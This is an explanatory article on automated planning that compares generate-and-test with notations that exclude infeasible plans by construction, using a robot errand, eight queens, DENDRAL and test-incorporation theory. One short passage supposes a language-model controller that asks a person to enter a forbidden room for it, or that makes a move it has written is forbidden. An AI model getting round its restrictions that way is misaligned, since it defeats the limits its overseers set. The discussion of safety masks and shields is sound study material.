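# Excluding infeasible actions by construction versus generating plans and testing them

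## Planning problems, generators and tests

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with choosing a sequence of actions before carrying it out. A program that does this, called a planner, must nearly always respect constraints: some actions are impossible at a given moment, some break a rule, and some sequences end badly. The planner can generate candidate plans freely and reject those that break a constraint. Alternatively, its designer can give it a notation that can express only plans that satisfy the constraints. Real systems mostly combine the two methods. The combination affects how long the planner runs and which good plans it can find, and people disagree about whether it also affects how dangerous a capable planner would be.

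### States, actions and plans

A planning problem starts from a model of the world. Poole and Mackworth's textbook chapter *Representing States, Actions, and Goals* (2023) uses a small model in which a robot called Rob moves around a ring of four places: a coffee shop, Sam's office, a laboratory and a mail room. A state is a complete description of the modelled world. It consists of five features: where Rob is, whether Rob has coffee, whether Sam wants coffee, whether mail is waiting, and whether Rob has the mail. Four places and four yes-or-no features make 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64 states.

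An action turns one state into another. Each action has a precondition, which must hold before the action can happen, and an effect, which is the list of features that change. To pick up coffee, Rob must be at the coffee shop and must not already be holding coffee. Afterwards, Rob has coffee and every other feature stays as it was. Moving clockwise or counterclockwise has no precondition. Mathematically, an action is a partial function from states to states, which gives a next state only when the precondition holds.

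A planning problem consists of the model, an initial state and a goal. In this example, Rob starts in the laboratory with nothing in hand, there is no mail, and Sam wants coffee. The goal is that Sam no longer wants coffee. A plan is a finite sequence of actions, and it solves the problem if each action's precondition holds when the action is taken and the final state satisfies the goal. The shortest solutions here have five actions. Rob can go counterclockwise to the office and then to the coffee shop, pick up a coffee, go back clockwise to the office and deliver it. Going clockwise to the coffee shop, through the mail room, takes the same number of moves.

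The model assumes that every action has one certain outcome and that nothing changes unless Rob acts. Few real environments are like that, but in *Deterministic State-Transition Systems*, Ghallab, Nau and colleagues (2025) think such models can still be worth having because they are relatively easy to build and use.

### Generator and test

Rob has six actions (two moves, plus picking up and delivering coffee and mail), so there are 6⁵ = 7,776 sequences of five actions. The simplest planner would list them all and check each one. This procedure is called generate-and-test. The generator is the part of a problem solver that produces candidates, and the test is the part that accepts or rejects each finished candidate.

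Generate-and-test always works on a finite problem, given enough time, but the time needed grows quickly with the size of the problem. *Solving CSPs by Searching* gives figures for problems in which a program must choose a value for each of several variables. With five variables and four possible values for each, there are 1,024 candidates. With fifteen variables there are about a billion, and with thirty there are too many to test.

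Most of Rob's 7,776 sequences are infeasible. Many of them begin with delivering a coffee that Rob does not have. A planner that builds its plans one action at a time, considering only actions whose preconditions hold, never generates such sequences. From Rob's starting state it can build 2 sequences of one action, 4 of two, 10 of three, 20 of four and 50 of five. Of those 50, 2 reach the goal. The generator now checks the preconditions, so the test only has to check the goal.

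A generator is sound if every plan it produces is feasible, meaning that the plan satisfies every stated constraint of the problem. It is complete if it can produce every feasible plan. Either property is easy to achieve alone. A generator that produces every possible sequence is complete, and one that repeatedly prints a single known solution is sound.

The same problem can sometimes be solved either by testing candidates or by generating only valid ones. *Solving CSPs by Searching* has an example with three variables, A, B and C, each taking a value from 1 to 4, where A must be smaller than B and B smaller than C. Plain generate-and-test goes through 64 candidates to find the four solutions. Checking each constraint as soon as its variables have values reduces this to 8 full candidates and 16 partial ones. But a generator could also leave out one of the four numbers and assign the other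 three to A, B and C in increasing order. This produces exactly the four solutions, so no test is needed.

*Generating provably solvable instances for testing solvers* (2026) describes a less toy-like case, from software testing. The task is to generate problems for a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that make a set of logical conditions hold. Every problem should have a solution, so that a solver that reports "unsolvable" must be wrong. The generator picks the solution first and then builds a problem that this solution satisfies, which guarantees that the problem is solvable. It can in principle produce every solvable problem, because each one has a solution from which the generator could have started. It cannot help check that a solver recognizes an unsolvable problem, because it never produces one.

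### Impossible, forbidden and harmful

"Constraint" can mean different things, and the difference matters a good deal once the planner controls something real. Some constraints describe what is impossible. For example, the robot Rob cannot pick up coffee in the laboratory because there is none there. The designer writes this into the model so that the plans will work, and if the designer forgets, the robot tries to pick up coffee there and fails.

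Now suppose the building's managers ban Rob from the mail room, although it is still physically able to enter. The designer can make the ban a precondition of moving, so that the move towards the mail room is unavailable from the two places next to it. The planner then handles the ban exactly as it handles a physical impossibility. Alternatively, the designer can leave the moves alone and check each plan against what Poole and Mackworth call a maintenance goal, a condition that must hold in every state along the way. They note that maintenance goals are often safety goals. Either method rules out one of the two five-action plans and leaves the other. A valid action is one that the constraints permit in the present state, whether the constraints come from physics or from the managers.

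A feasible plan can still be unsafe. A plan is safe if it does not lead to an outcome that the designer wants ruled out, whether or not any stated constraint forbids it. Suppose Sam's doctor has told Sam to give up coffee. Every step of the surviving plan is possible and permitted, so the plan is feasible, but it ends with Sam drinking something harmful. None of the five features records Sam's health, so no constraint written in terms of them could have caught the problem. An infeasible plan can also be safe, since most visits to the mail room would presumably have hurt nobody.

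A model can also exclude events that are possible in the world. One of the textbook's rules for the robot Rob is that once it has coffee, it keeps the coffee until delivery. According to the chapter, this implies that Rob cannot drop the coffee and that nobody can steal it. No plan in this model contains a spill, because the model has no way to express one, but a real robot could still spill the coffee.

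### Eight queens

The eight-queens puzzle shows the effect of moving constraints out of the test one at a time. The task is to place eight queens on an 8 × 8 chessboard so that no two share a row, column or diagonal. Tesler (2001), in *n-Queens*, gives the exact number of candidates for three ways of writing down an arrangement. The puzzle has 92 solutions in all three cases.

| Form of the candidate | Built into the form | Left to the test | Candidates | Candidates per solution |
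|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight different squares | Number of queens | Rows, columns, diagonals | 4,426,165,368 | about 48 million |
| One queen in each row | Number of queens, rows | Columns, diagonals | 16,777,216 | about 182,000 |
| One queen in each row and each column | Number of queens, rows, columns | Diagonals | 40,320 | about 438 |

Even the loosest form in the table fixes the number of queens at eight. Without that limit, each of the 64 squares could be occupied or empty, which gives 2⁶⁴ possible boards, about 18 quintillion.

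The second form is a list of eight numbers that give the column of the queen in each row, from the first row to the eighth. Every list places exactly one queen in each row, so the program does not have to check for two queens in the same row. Two queens can still share a column if a number appears twice. The third form bans repeats, so each candidate is a permutation, an ordering of the eight column numbers.

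Neither step loses a solution, because eight queens that cannot share a row must occupy all eight rows, one in each, and the same goes for columns. *The N-Queens Puzzle*, a programming tutorial, points out that every solution is a permutation but some permutations are not solutions. The list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, for instance, puts all eight queens on one long diagonal. The permutation generator is therefore complete for the puzzle but sound only for the rules about rows and columns.

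So the diagonals still need a test. mathspp's *In how many ways can you place 8 queens on a chessboard?* gives a short Python program in which one line generates the permutations and the next lines test the diagonals. For each queen, the program computes the row number minus the column number, and the sum of the two. Two queens on the same diagonal have the same difference or the same sum, so the program accepts a board only if all eight differences are distinct and all eight sums are distinct. It accepts 92 of the 40,320 boards.

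A program can test unfinished boards. Tesler also gives a program that uses the one-queen-per-row form and adds one queen at a time. It gives up on a board as soon as two queens attack each other. It goes through 15,721 full and partial boards and rejects 13,664 of them. Without the early check, the same search would go through 19,173,961.

### What the puzzle leaves open

It is not obvious whether Tesler's program excludes attacked squares or just rejects them quickly. With a small change, it would first find the unattacked squares in the next row and place queens only on those. It would produce the same boards but never place a queen under attack. Whether the original program also excludes attacked squares by construction depends on how the term is defined, and it is unclear whether the distinction matters if the output is identical.

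Someone had to notice that a solution to the queens problem is a permutation, and a program that exploits this fact is less flexible. In *The Test Incorporation Theory of Problem Solving*, their account of moving conditions from the test into the generator, Dietterich and Bennett observe that a solver becomes harder to modify once the two are merged. For example, the permutation program still works without the diagonal test for placing eight rooks, which attack only along rows and columns. But placing eight bishops, which attack only along diagonals and may share a row, requires a different generator.

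Exclusion can also lose solutions. The row and column steps lost none because the rules of the puzzle imply them. A designer who also required a queen in one of the corners would have far fewer candidates to check but would lose 76 of the 92 solutions, and nothing in the program's output would reveal the loss. Keeping every step valid doesn't guarantee a way to finish, either. *The profile of the backtrack tree for the eight queens problem* (Luschny, 2018) lists 312 ways to fill the first seven rows without an attack, and only 92 of them leave a safe square for the eighth queen.

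The chess example cannot show whether any of this makes an agent safer, because in chess the stated rules are all there is to get right. Rob's designers have a harder problem, because their stated rules can leave out something that matters. A perfectly sound generator would still have sent Sam the coffee, and a test based on the same five features would have allowed it. A test can also make its own mistakes and pass a candidate that a better generator could never have produced.

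## What it means for a representation to exclude a plan

Tesler's queens program and the altered version, which never places a queen under attack, both check for attacks. Exclusion by construction can distinguish them only if it depends on what a program can represent, regardless of how it checks internally.

### Two conditions on an encoding

An encoding consists of a set *R* of expressions that a planner can write down and a decoder *d* that turns each expression into a plan. Let *F* be the set of feasible plans. The encoding is sound, meaning that it excludes infeasible plans by construction, if *d*(*r*) is in *F* for every *r* in *R*. It is complete if every plan in *F* equals *d*(*r*) for at least one *r* in *R*.

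Wayne's *Constructive vs Predicative Data* gives the example of producing two-digit numbers that contain a nine, of which there are 18. An encoding whose expressions are the numbers from 90 to 99 is sound, but it leaves out 19, 29 and six other solutions. Allowing every number from 10 to 99 makes it complete, but then 72 of the 90 expressions are wrong. Wayne also describes an encoding that is both sound and complete: take any number from 10 to 99, pick one of its digits and change that digit to a nine. All 180 of the resulting expressions are correct, but 19 of them produce 99, while every other solution has only nine or ten. A program that chose expressions at random would therefore produce 99 about twice as often as any other solution.

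This kind of unevenness bothers people who design evolutionary algorithms, which search by repeatedly varying and selecting candidate solutions. In *Evolutionary Algorithms, Homomorphous Mappings, and Constrained Parameter Optimization*, Koziel and Michalewicz list soundness and completeness among the conditions for a good decoder, and add that every feasible solution should have the same number of expressions. They also say that the decoder should be fast and that small changes in an expression should make small changes in the solution. They trace the list to a 1994 study by Palmer and Kershenbaum.

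One of their examples is a decoder that packs a knapsack. An expression is a list of items in some order, and the decoder goes down the list and takes each item that still fits. Suppose the knapsack holds 10 kilograms and the items weigh 6, 5 and 4. The order 6, 5, 4 packs the 6 and the 4, because the 5 doesn't fit after the 6. Three of the six possible orders produce this packing, and the other three pack the 5 and the 4. No order produces an overweight knapsack, so the encoding is sound. It is far from complete, because the orders produce only two of the six feasible packings (counting the empty knapsack).

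If every item is worth having, this loses no optimal packing, because each missing packing has room for another item. Koziel and Michalewicz report a similar comment from a colleague, Davis, who thought an encoding might benefit from leaving out poor solutions as long as it can express the best one. But "poor" here means poor by the stated objective, and a person who wanted to leave room for a raincoat could not express that packing in this notation.

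### Neighbouring techniques

Several other techniques also keep bad plans from being carried out and are easily confused with exclusion. The example of Rob, the robot banned from the mail room, illustrates the differences. In an encoding that excludes the banned routes, a route could be a list of place names chosen from the laboratory, the office and the coffee shop. The decoder would turn the names into moves and always route Rob between the laboratory and the coffee shop by way of the office, so no list could send him through the mail room.

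The remaining techniques all keep the forbidden move in the notation. An action mask, which lists the valid actions in each state, rules out the clockwise move while Rob is in the laboratory. A planner that prunes adds the clockwise move to its plan, finds that the unfinished plan puts Rob in the mail room, and discards that plan and every possible continuation of it. Michalewicz's *A Survey of Constraint Handling Techniques in Evolutionary Computation Methods* calls plain rejection the simplest approach. With this approach, the planner writes out all five actions before it tests the plan and discards it.

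Repair turns an infeasible candidate into a feasible one, for instance by replacing Rob's two clockwise moves with two counterclockwise ones. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards which actions to take. *Provably safe* methods in this field include two kinds of repair, which *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls action replacement and action projection. Replacement substitutes some safe action, and projection substitutes the closest safe one. Both change the action after the program has chosen it, whereas a mask removes unsafe actions before the choice.

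A penalty lowers a bad plan's score but still allows the plan to be selected. Coello Coello (2002), in *Theoretical and numerical constraint-handling techniques used with evolutionary algorithms*, explains why the size of the penalty is hard to get right. If it is too low, the search spends much of its time among infeasible candidates. If it is too high, the search stays away from the edge of the feasible region, where many problems have their best solution. The ideal penalty is just large enough to stop infeasible candidates from winning, but designers often don't know where the edge is.

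| Technique | When the constraint applies | Does the bad candidate ever exist? | What feedback the planner gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluding encoding | In the design of the notation or decoder | Not as an expression | None, since there is nothing to report |
| Action mask | In each state, before the choice | Only as an action that is switched off | Usually the list of valid actions |
| Pruning | After each addition to a plan | As an unfinished plan | This beginning fails |
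| Repair or projection | After the choice, before use | Yes, until the repair | None, unless the designer adds it |
| Penalty | During scoring | Yes, and it can still win | A lower score |
| Rejection | After the plan is complete | Yes, in full | At most, that the plan failed |

In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) similarly sort safety methods for robot arms by whether they apply before the robot starts, while it generates actions, or during physical execution. They warn that safety at one stage does not guarantee safety at the next. For example, a valid plan can still lead to a harmful movement when the robot touches something.

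Genocop, a system that Koziel and Michalewicz describe, fits none of the rows neatly. Its candidates are lists of numbers that must satisfy linear constraints, for example that two numbers add up to no more than 10. Before changing one number, Genocop computes which values the constraints allow given the others, and picks from those. If the search starts from a feasible list, every later list is feasible too. The generator is therefore sound, but the encoding is not, because it can still represent infeasible lists such as (9, 9). A programmer who added a careless new way of changing a list could produce one.

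### Hard cases

If the program that computes Rob's mask checks the precondition of each of the six actions, it is doing generate-and-test on a small scale, with six candidates at a time. To build every valid plan of up to five actions, the program does this for 37 unfinished plans (counting the empty one), for a total of 222 checks. Plain generate-and-test would write out 7,776 complete sequences.

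Whether the mask excludes anything therefore depends on what counts as the planner. The definition holds for the part that chooses among valid actions, since that part cannot express an invalid one, but it fails if the planner includes the mask program, which handles every action. It seems most useful to define the planner as whatever compares candidates by how well they serve the goal. That leaves out the mask program, which only checks whether each action is valid and does not estimate how much time Rob would save by going through the mail room.

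Koziel and Michalewicz's own decoder involves even more hidden checking. It handles problems in which the feasible solutions form a convex region, one with no dents or holes. The search algorithm works inside a cube, where every point is allowed. For each point, the decoder calculates the direction from the cube's centre and the fraction of the distance to the surface. It then starts from a chosen point inside the feasible region and moves in the same direction, the same fraction of the way to that region's edge. Each feasible solution therefore corresponds to exactly one point in the cube. The decoder finds the edge by binary search, repeatedly halving an interval and checking whether a point is inside or outside the region. These checks constantly encounter infeasible points, but the search algorithm never has to score one, so by the definition this is a rather pure case of exclusion.

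Sampling works differently. In *Constraints-of-Thought* (Alrashedy, Srihari and colleagues, 2025), a language model proposes actions and a checker drops the invalid ones before they enter the search tree. This excludes invalid actions from the tree search, but the language model has already produced them because they looked promising. A loop over all six of Rob's actions has no bias towards those that look promising.

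*The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026), a design for AI agents, aims for the stronger property. It gives unsafe actions zero probability while the agent is generating its choice, so no filter has to catch them later. This meets the definition if the designers have described the safe actions correctly. The paper's argument against filters, that whoever writes one must anticipate every possible violation, is less convincing because any list of forbidden actions has that problem. A mask computed from an incomplete blocklist has the same gaps as a filter that uses it. Both methods can avoid those gaps by listing the permitted actions instead.

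A plan can also be missing from one encoding, such as a command language, and present in another, such as English. A language model that controls Rob may have no command for entering the mail room but still write in its reasoning that the mail room would be quicker. This is harmless if the model doesn't act on the thought, but a model that can send messages might ask Sam to fetch something from the mail room. That breaks the rule if the managers cared about what leaves the room, but not if they cared only about where Rob goes. Conversely, a model can write that a move is forbidden and then make it, because, as Alrashedy and colleagues observe, written reasoning does not by itself restrict the available actions.

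### "Make illegal states unrepresentable"

Programmers know exclusion by construction by the phrase "Make illegal states unrepresentable". The phrase seems to have first appeared in Jane Street's *Effective ML*, a blog post of 22 April 2010. In it Yaron Minsky, who works at the trading firm, included the phrase in a list of nine lessons from guest lectures on the ML family of programming languages. *Designing with types*, from the tutorial F# for Fun and Profit, credits the phrase to Minsky. By 2024 the idea had reached Java, one of the most widely used languages, when Oracle (2024) published an article by its Java team that treats it as a guiding principle.

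Minsky's article *OCaml For the Masses* gives the example of a program that keeps a record of a network connection. The record contains the connection's state, which can be connecting, connected or disconnected, and five optional fields, such as the time of disconnection and a session identifier. Three states and five fields that may be present or absent make 96 combinations, but only four make sense. For instance, a disconnected connection should not have a session identifier. Minsky's revised version gives each state its own kind of record, containing only the fields that belong to it, so only the four sensible combinations can be represented. The compiler, which translates source code into a form a computer can run, rejects code that tries to build any other combination.

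"Parse, don't validate," an essay Alexis King published in November 2019, compares two functions that both check whether a list is empty and stop the program if it is. If the list isn't empty, the validating function returns nothing, so later code has only the original list and may have to check it again. The parsing function instead returns a new kind of value, made of a first element and a possibly empty list of the rest. This value can't be empty because it always has a first element, so it records that the check took place.

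*Names are not type safety* (King, 2020) distinguishes types that cannot express an invalid value from types that only guard against one. A type with exactly five cases, One to Five, cannot express 6. A programmer could instead wrap an ordinary integer in a new name and let only one trusted module create wrapped values, after checking that they lie between 1 and 5. The two look interchangeable from outside the module, but the wrapped value is still an integer, which could be 6, so the guarantee depends on everyone who edits the module. King shows that one harmless-looking line, which asks the compiler to generate routine code, can let the rest of a program create an empty list of a type meant to be non-empty. Genocop's guarantee also depends on its code rather than on its representation.

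Wayne finds that constraints are much harder to build into a notation when extra information can break them, such as a rule that a password may not contain the username. Many safety rules have this form. Suppose Rob must never carry coffee and mail together. An errand with coffee and an errand with mail each obey the rule, but combining them can break it. A designer can sometimes get around this by changing the features. Rob's model has one yes-or-no feature for coffee and another for mail. Replacing them with a single feature whose value is "empty", "coffee" or "mail" reduces the model from 64 states to 48, none of which has Rob carrying both. The real robot may still be able to hold both, so the designer also has to make sure that picking up mail requires empty hands.

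avdi.codes' *Dont throw away invalid data* objects to the slogan because users constantly bring legitimate cases that nobody foresaw, and the software then discards what they typed. Wayne answers by distinguishing invalid data from data that is merely undesirable. For example, a program might save an account that lacks a required emergency contact but block its owner from using the service until they add one.

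### The regress argument

A sceptic can say that exclusion by construction still requires testing, because someone has to establish that every expression stands for a feasible plan. King's five-case type works because a compiler checks the code that uses it. The permutation encoding for the queens works because a person compared it with the rules of chess. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) uses an algorithm to work out in advance which actions a controller may take after each recent history. The algorithm removes actions that could break a safety rule, then actions that could lead to a history with no safe action left, and repeats this until nothing changes. On this view, exclusion by construction is just generate-and-test done earlier. The designer who tried an encoding that allowed infeasible plans, then replaced it with a stricter one, was also doing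 generate-and-test, with encodings as the candidates.

An encoding deserves no more trust than the check that justifies it, but that check can be an argument about all plans, so nobody has to inspect each one. In the eight queens problem, if a plan lists each queen's column and the list has no repeats, two queens can't share a column. Nobody has to search the 40,320 permutations for that error. The algorithm of Cano and colleagues comes closer to checking each plan, since it goes through the histories one by one.

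Even when exclusion is only an earlier test, the timing still matters. A program that checks its input piece by piece may act on the valid part before it finds the invalid part, and *Parse, don't validate* points out that it may then be unable to undo what it did. The problem is worse for robots because many physical actions are irreversible.

An imperfect test also lets more bad plans through the more of them it checks. If it wrongly passes one bad plan in a thousand, a planner that submits 10,000 bad plans will get about ten through. An encoding proved sound has no such error rate, however long the search runs, but if a mistake in the proof hides a flaw in the encoding, that flaw is present in every run.

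The two approaches also differ in how much the planner can influence the check. A check that finished before the planner started cannot have been affected by anything the planner wrote, unless the planner also helped write the encoding. A run-time test judges material that the planner chose, though some tests give the planner much less room to influence the result than others. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a robot agent called Thea, in which a language model decides where to go. Just before the robot moves, a separate program takes a fresh reading of the free space around it, shortens any direct movement that would go too far, and blocks navigation if no direction is clear. Because the program acts after the model has chosen, it repairs or rejects the choice rather than excluding it in advance. But the model cannot skip the check, and its reasons for moving cannot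 affect the result, because the check depends on measured distances.

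## Moving a test into the generator

In a 1969 article, Allen Newell suggested that every problem-solving method is an improved form of generate-and-test. He hoped this would explain why general methods tend to be slow and fast methods tend to be narrow. In *The Test Incorporation Hypothesis and the Weak Methods* (1986), Bennett and Dietterich wrote that few researchers had pursued the idea, and they proposed one kind of improvement that might account for all the others. They called it test incorporation, which means changing a generator so that every candidate it produces is certain to pass part of the test.

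For example, a naive program can solve x + 3 = 10 by generating whole numbers one after another and testing each. Subtracting 3 from both sides moves the test into the generator, which then produces only 7 and needs no separate test. But the new generator can't solve x² − 5x + 6 = 0, which the old one could have solved with only a change of test. Incorporating a test this way gains speed, which Newell called power, but loses generality.

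### The three steps

Dietterich and Bennett divide the work into three steps: find a separable part of the test, find the place in the generator where it can act, and make the change. Their example is finding all pairs of full brothers in a database that records people's sex and parents. To pass the test, *x* and *y* must be different males, and two different people, *m* and *f*, must each be a parent of both. The naive generator lists every way to assign people to these four variables. With 100 people in the database, half of them male, that makes 100⁴ candidates, or 100 million.

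The condition that *x* is male can be separated from the rest of the test. If the database can list the males directly, the generator can take *x* from that list, which leaves 50 million candidates. If the database can also look up a person's parents, the generator can take *m* and *f* from the parents of *x*. Each person has at most two parents on record, so at most 50 × 2 × 2 × 100 = 20,000 candidates remain.

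The generator can also replace the check that *m* and *f* differ. It stores the parents of *x* it has already found and pairs each new parent only with earlier ones, so it never pairs a parent with itself. Dietterich and Bennett point out that this fails if the database lists a parent twice. If the mother of *x* appears twice, for example, the generator pairs her with herself, and without the check the program can report half-brothers as full brothers.

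Some improvements need facts that the test doesn't contain. For example, everyone has exactly two biological parents, so the generator could stop searching once it has found two. Moving the test's conditions into the generator would never produce this shortcut, because the test requires two shared parents but doesn't rule out a third.

### Deriving heuristic search

Bennett and Dietterich's test incorporation hypothesis is that every problem-solving method can be derived from naive generate-and-test by repeatedly moving tests into the generator. They tried it on the "weak methods", general search techniques that need little knowledge of the problem. For the hypothesis to mean anything, the initial generator must contain only the knowledge of how to produce candidates, and the initial test only the knowledge of how to recognize a solution.

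Heuristic search is a weak method that builds plans step by step and explores the promising ones first. The robot Rob's coffee errand illustrates its derivation. At first, the generator produces whole five-action sequences, and the test examines each one once it is complete.

Bennett and Dietterich then replace this generator with one that extends partial plans. Its memory at first holds only the empty plan. The generator picks a plan from the memory and, independently, an action. A small test inside the generator checks whether the action is possible at the end of that plan. If it is, the generator adds the action to the plan and stores the longer plan. If the longer plan is complete, the generator also outputs it as a candidate. Rob's plans of up to five actions require 222 checks, of which 86 succeed.

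The next change is to have the generator pick the plan first and then propose only actions whose preconditions hold for that plan. This makes the small test unnecessary, and Rob's generator now proposes only the 86 valid extensions.

Finally, parts of the main test become preferences about which plan to extend and which action to add. For example, a program can prefer actions that reduce the difference between the current state and the goal, a method called means-ends analysis. Rob's planner would prefer moves towards the coffee shop until the robot had coffee, then moves towards Sam's office, and would find a five-action plan without any wrong turns.

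This last change stretches the definition of test incorporation. A preference only affects the order of the search, so it doesn't guarantee that candidates will pass any part of the test. If Rob's planner only prefers to avoid the mail room, it will still try going there whenever the other routes fail. Bennett and Dietterich also count depth-first search as test incorporation. Depth-first search always extends the newest plan, but the test doesn't depend on how new a plan is.

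### The counterexample

Simple hill climbing starts with one candidate and keeps moving to a better neighbour until no neighbour is better. Bennett and Dietterich tried to derive hill climbing from a procedure that compares all candidates to find the best, but found that test incorporation alone was not enough.

Hill climbing finds the best candidate only under certain conditions. One is that there is a single hill:

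*For every candidate s, if s is better than every candidate one move away, then s is the best of all.*

The other condition is that no two neighbouring candidates are equally good, because a hill-climbing search surrounded by equally good candidates has no better one to move to. Both conditions depend on the generator, which determines which candidates are neighbours, and on the test, which determines which are better.

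Suppose five positions in a row have heights 1, 3, 2, 5 and 4. A climber that starts at the left end and moves uphill one place at a time gets stuck at height 3, but one that can move up to two places at a time reaches height 5 from any position. The test is the same for both climbers because the heights are the same, but the first has two hills and the second has one, so the number of hills depends on the generator as well as the test. The one-queen-per-row form of the eight-queens puzzle also depends on both, because the generator fixes the number of queens and the test forbids them to share a row.

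Examining the generator or the test separately therefore cannot show that hill climbing will work. Someone has to notice how the two are related and restate "best of all" as "better than every neighbour". The restated test can be incorporated into the generator, which keeps one candidate and accepts only moves that improve it. When no such move is left, the current candidate is the answer and needs no further test.

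Bennett and Dietterich accept that this refutes the hypothesis. They propose keeping test incorporation and adding other transformations that reformulate the test, drawing on earlier work by Saul Amarel. The amended theory is easier to defend but claims much less, because enough reformulation could turn generate-and-test into practically any program.

### The safe

All of this assumes that the designer can look inside the test. Bennett and Dietterich use a combination safe as an example of a test that nobody can look inside. With three numbers from 0 to 99, there are a million possible combinations, and a failed attempt rules out only one. A burglar who guesses at random and forgets earlier guesses needs a million attempts on average. Remembering the failures is the only thing that helps, and it cuts the average to about half a million.

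Sometimes the generator is closed, so the test can't be moved into it. Bennett and Dietterich mention a program that displays bulletin board messages one at a time. The reader knows which ones are relevant but cannot tell the program, and so must step through them all.

Tests of a plan's safety can be opaque in the same way. A human supervisor who rejects plans without giving reasons presents the designer with much the same problem as the safe. The designer can stop the planner from proposing those exact plans again but can't build the supervisor's standard into the generator.

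### Learning from failures during the search

Remembering failed candidates is a form of test incorporation, which Bennett and Dietterich call run-time incorporation because the information arrives while the program is running. How much it helps depends on how much the test reveals. Dietterich and Bennett illustrate this with a game of guessing a number between 1 and 100. If the only answers are "right" and "wrong", a player may need 100 guesses. If a wrong guess also gets the answer "too high" or "too low", the player can discard half of the remaining numbers each time and needs at most seven.

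Modern SAT solvers go further with a technique called clause learning. When a solver reaches a contradiction, it traces which of its choices were responsible. Suppose it has set thirty variables to true or false and finds that setting *a* and *b* to true was enough to cause the contradiction. It then adds a new condition, or clause, that *a* and *b* may not both be true. From then on, whenever it sets *a* to true, it immediately sets *b* to false.

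Remembering failed candidates excludes only one candidate per failure. A solver can exclude more by learning a clause that rules out just the choices that conflicted. In a problem with fifty true-or-false variables, a clause that rules out one combination of values for two of them excludes a quarter of all possible assignments, most of which the solver has never tried. The clause excludes no solutions, because it follows logically from the original conditions. This technique requires an open test, one whose conditions the solver can read to find out which choices conflicted. Learned clauses take up memory and slow down each step, so solvers regularly delete the less useful ones.

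### DENDRAL

Researchers moved tests into generators well before the practice had a name. DENDRAL, a program developed at Stanford in the 1960s, worked out the structure of unknown molecules. Its main evidence came from a mass spectrometer, an instrument that breaks molecules apart with an electron beam and records the masses and quantities of the fragments.

Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg's *On Generality and Problem Solving* describes the program as a form of generate-and-test. The Structure Generator produced possible arrangements of the atoms in a given chemical formula. The Predictor then calculated the spectrum each arrangement should give, which the program could compare with the real one. This worked for small molecules but not for larger ones, because the generator produced too many candidates and the test took too much computation. For the amino acid leucine, about 10,000 arrangements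 were possible and 3,275 were chemically plausible. A crude check against the spectrum during generation reduced these to 288. The Predictor then excluded 277, and the right answer tied for second place among the remaining 11.

The researchers moved more and more of the chemistry into the generator. In *HEURISTIC DENDRAL*, Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum describe BADLIST, a list of groups of atoms that they considered too unstable to exist. The generator checked this list before adding each atom, which is a form of pruning. A second list, GOODLIST, held groups that the spectrum showed to be present. The generator had to use each of these groups and treated it as a single large atom, so it could not build a structure without it. This is close to exclusion by construction. For the compound 3-octanone, the rules of bonding allowed 790 arrangements, of which 698 were chemically stable. Information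 from the spectrum reduced these to three, including the correct one.

In one failed attempt to move the test, the generator called the Predictor whenever it needed to check a partly built molecule. This was too slow, and the two programs were also mismatched. The Predictor's theory was most informative about the ends of a molecule, but the generator started at the centre and worked outwards, so the test was most useful late in the process, when little was left to decide. Feigenbaum and colleagues thought that fixing this would take considerable reprogramming. As with hill climbing, whether the test could be incorporated depended on how it fitted the generator.

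The successful approach used a separate program, the Planner, which analyzed the spectrum before the search began and gave the generator constraints on what the solution had to contain. Its rules came from the same theory as the Predictor's, rewritten as shortcuts for particular families of molecules. One amine (a type of compound containing nitrogen) with 20 carbon atoms had 14,715,813 possible structures. The mass spectrum alone reduced these to 1,284,792. Adding the number of methyl groups (carbon atoms with three hydrogens each), which came from a different instrument, left exactly one. In such cases, the test was unnecessary. The researchers estimated that the specialized methods were up to 30,000 times faster than the general ones.

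The program gave up generality for this speed. Its designers reported that it could match the best human experts on some families of molecules but performed at a novice's level or worse on most of chemistry. They kept the general generator and test for molecules that no specialist rules covered, so the program could still attempt those, though slowly.

Buchanan and colleagues warn that the shortcuts, which were approximations, could also make the program miss the correct structure. Moving an exact test into the generator does not carry this risk. BADLIST, for instance, ruled out any structure with two oxygen atoms joined to each other. Di-tert-butyl peroxide, which manufacturers use in making plastics, has that bond, so DENDRAL could not have identified it unless a chemist had first edited the list.

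### Programs that do the moving

Writing the specialist rules by hand was slow, so the DENDRAL group wrote another program to derive them from the theory of mass spectrometry. That program produced rules for several families of compounds, including amines, alcohols and ethers, and DENDRAL used those rules to solve problems.

Others tried to automate the process for wider classes of problems. Mostow and Hayes-Roth's *Operationalizing Heuristics* is about turning advice on the card game Hearts into instructions a computer could carry out. Tappel's *Some Algorithm Design Methods* (1980) sets out transformations that turn a description made of generators and constraints into an efficient algorithm, and uses them to derive a method for finding shortest paths. Mostow's *A Problem-Solver for Making Advice Operational* (1983) describes BAR, a system that could turn the same piece of advice into quite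 different procedures, although a person still had to choose among the plans for doing so.

In *A Universal Weak Method*, Laird and Newell (1983) instead designed a single problem solver that behaves like one weak method or another depending on what it knows about the task. Bennett and Dietterich object that their work shows how to combine pieces of knowledge but not how to convert a weak method into a stronger one.

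Moving tests into the generator cannot be fully automated for all programs. Dietterich and Bennett imagine a program that searches for the most efficient equivalent of any generate-and-test program. To confirm that two arbitrary programs are equivalent, it would have to solve the halting problem. That means deciding whether any given program will ever stop, which no program can do. More limited versions are possible, but they can take more time to improve a program than the improvement saves. If the task is to find out whether a list contains the number 40, such a version could search the list itself and then write a generator that prints the answer. This is no faster than searching the list.

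## Two planning problems rewritten so that bad states cannot be expressed

DENDRAL's designers put constraints into the program that generated the candidates. A designer can also put constraints into the description of a state, so that the planner cannot represent a bad state. A river-crossing puzzle shows how to do this by hand.

Three missionaries and three cannibals want to cross a river from the left bank to the right. Their boat holds at most two people and cannot cross empty. The cannibals eat any missionaries they outnumber on either bank or in the boat. In *On Representations of Problems of Reasoning about Actions* (1968), Saul Amarel reformulated this puzzle five times, and each version was easier to solve than the one before.

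### From names to numbers

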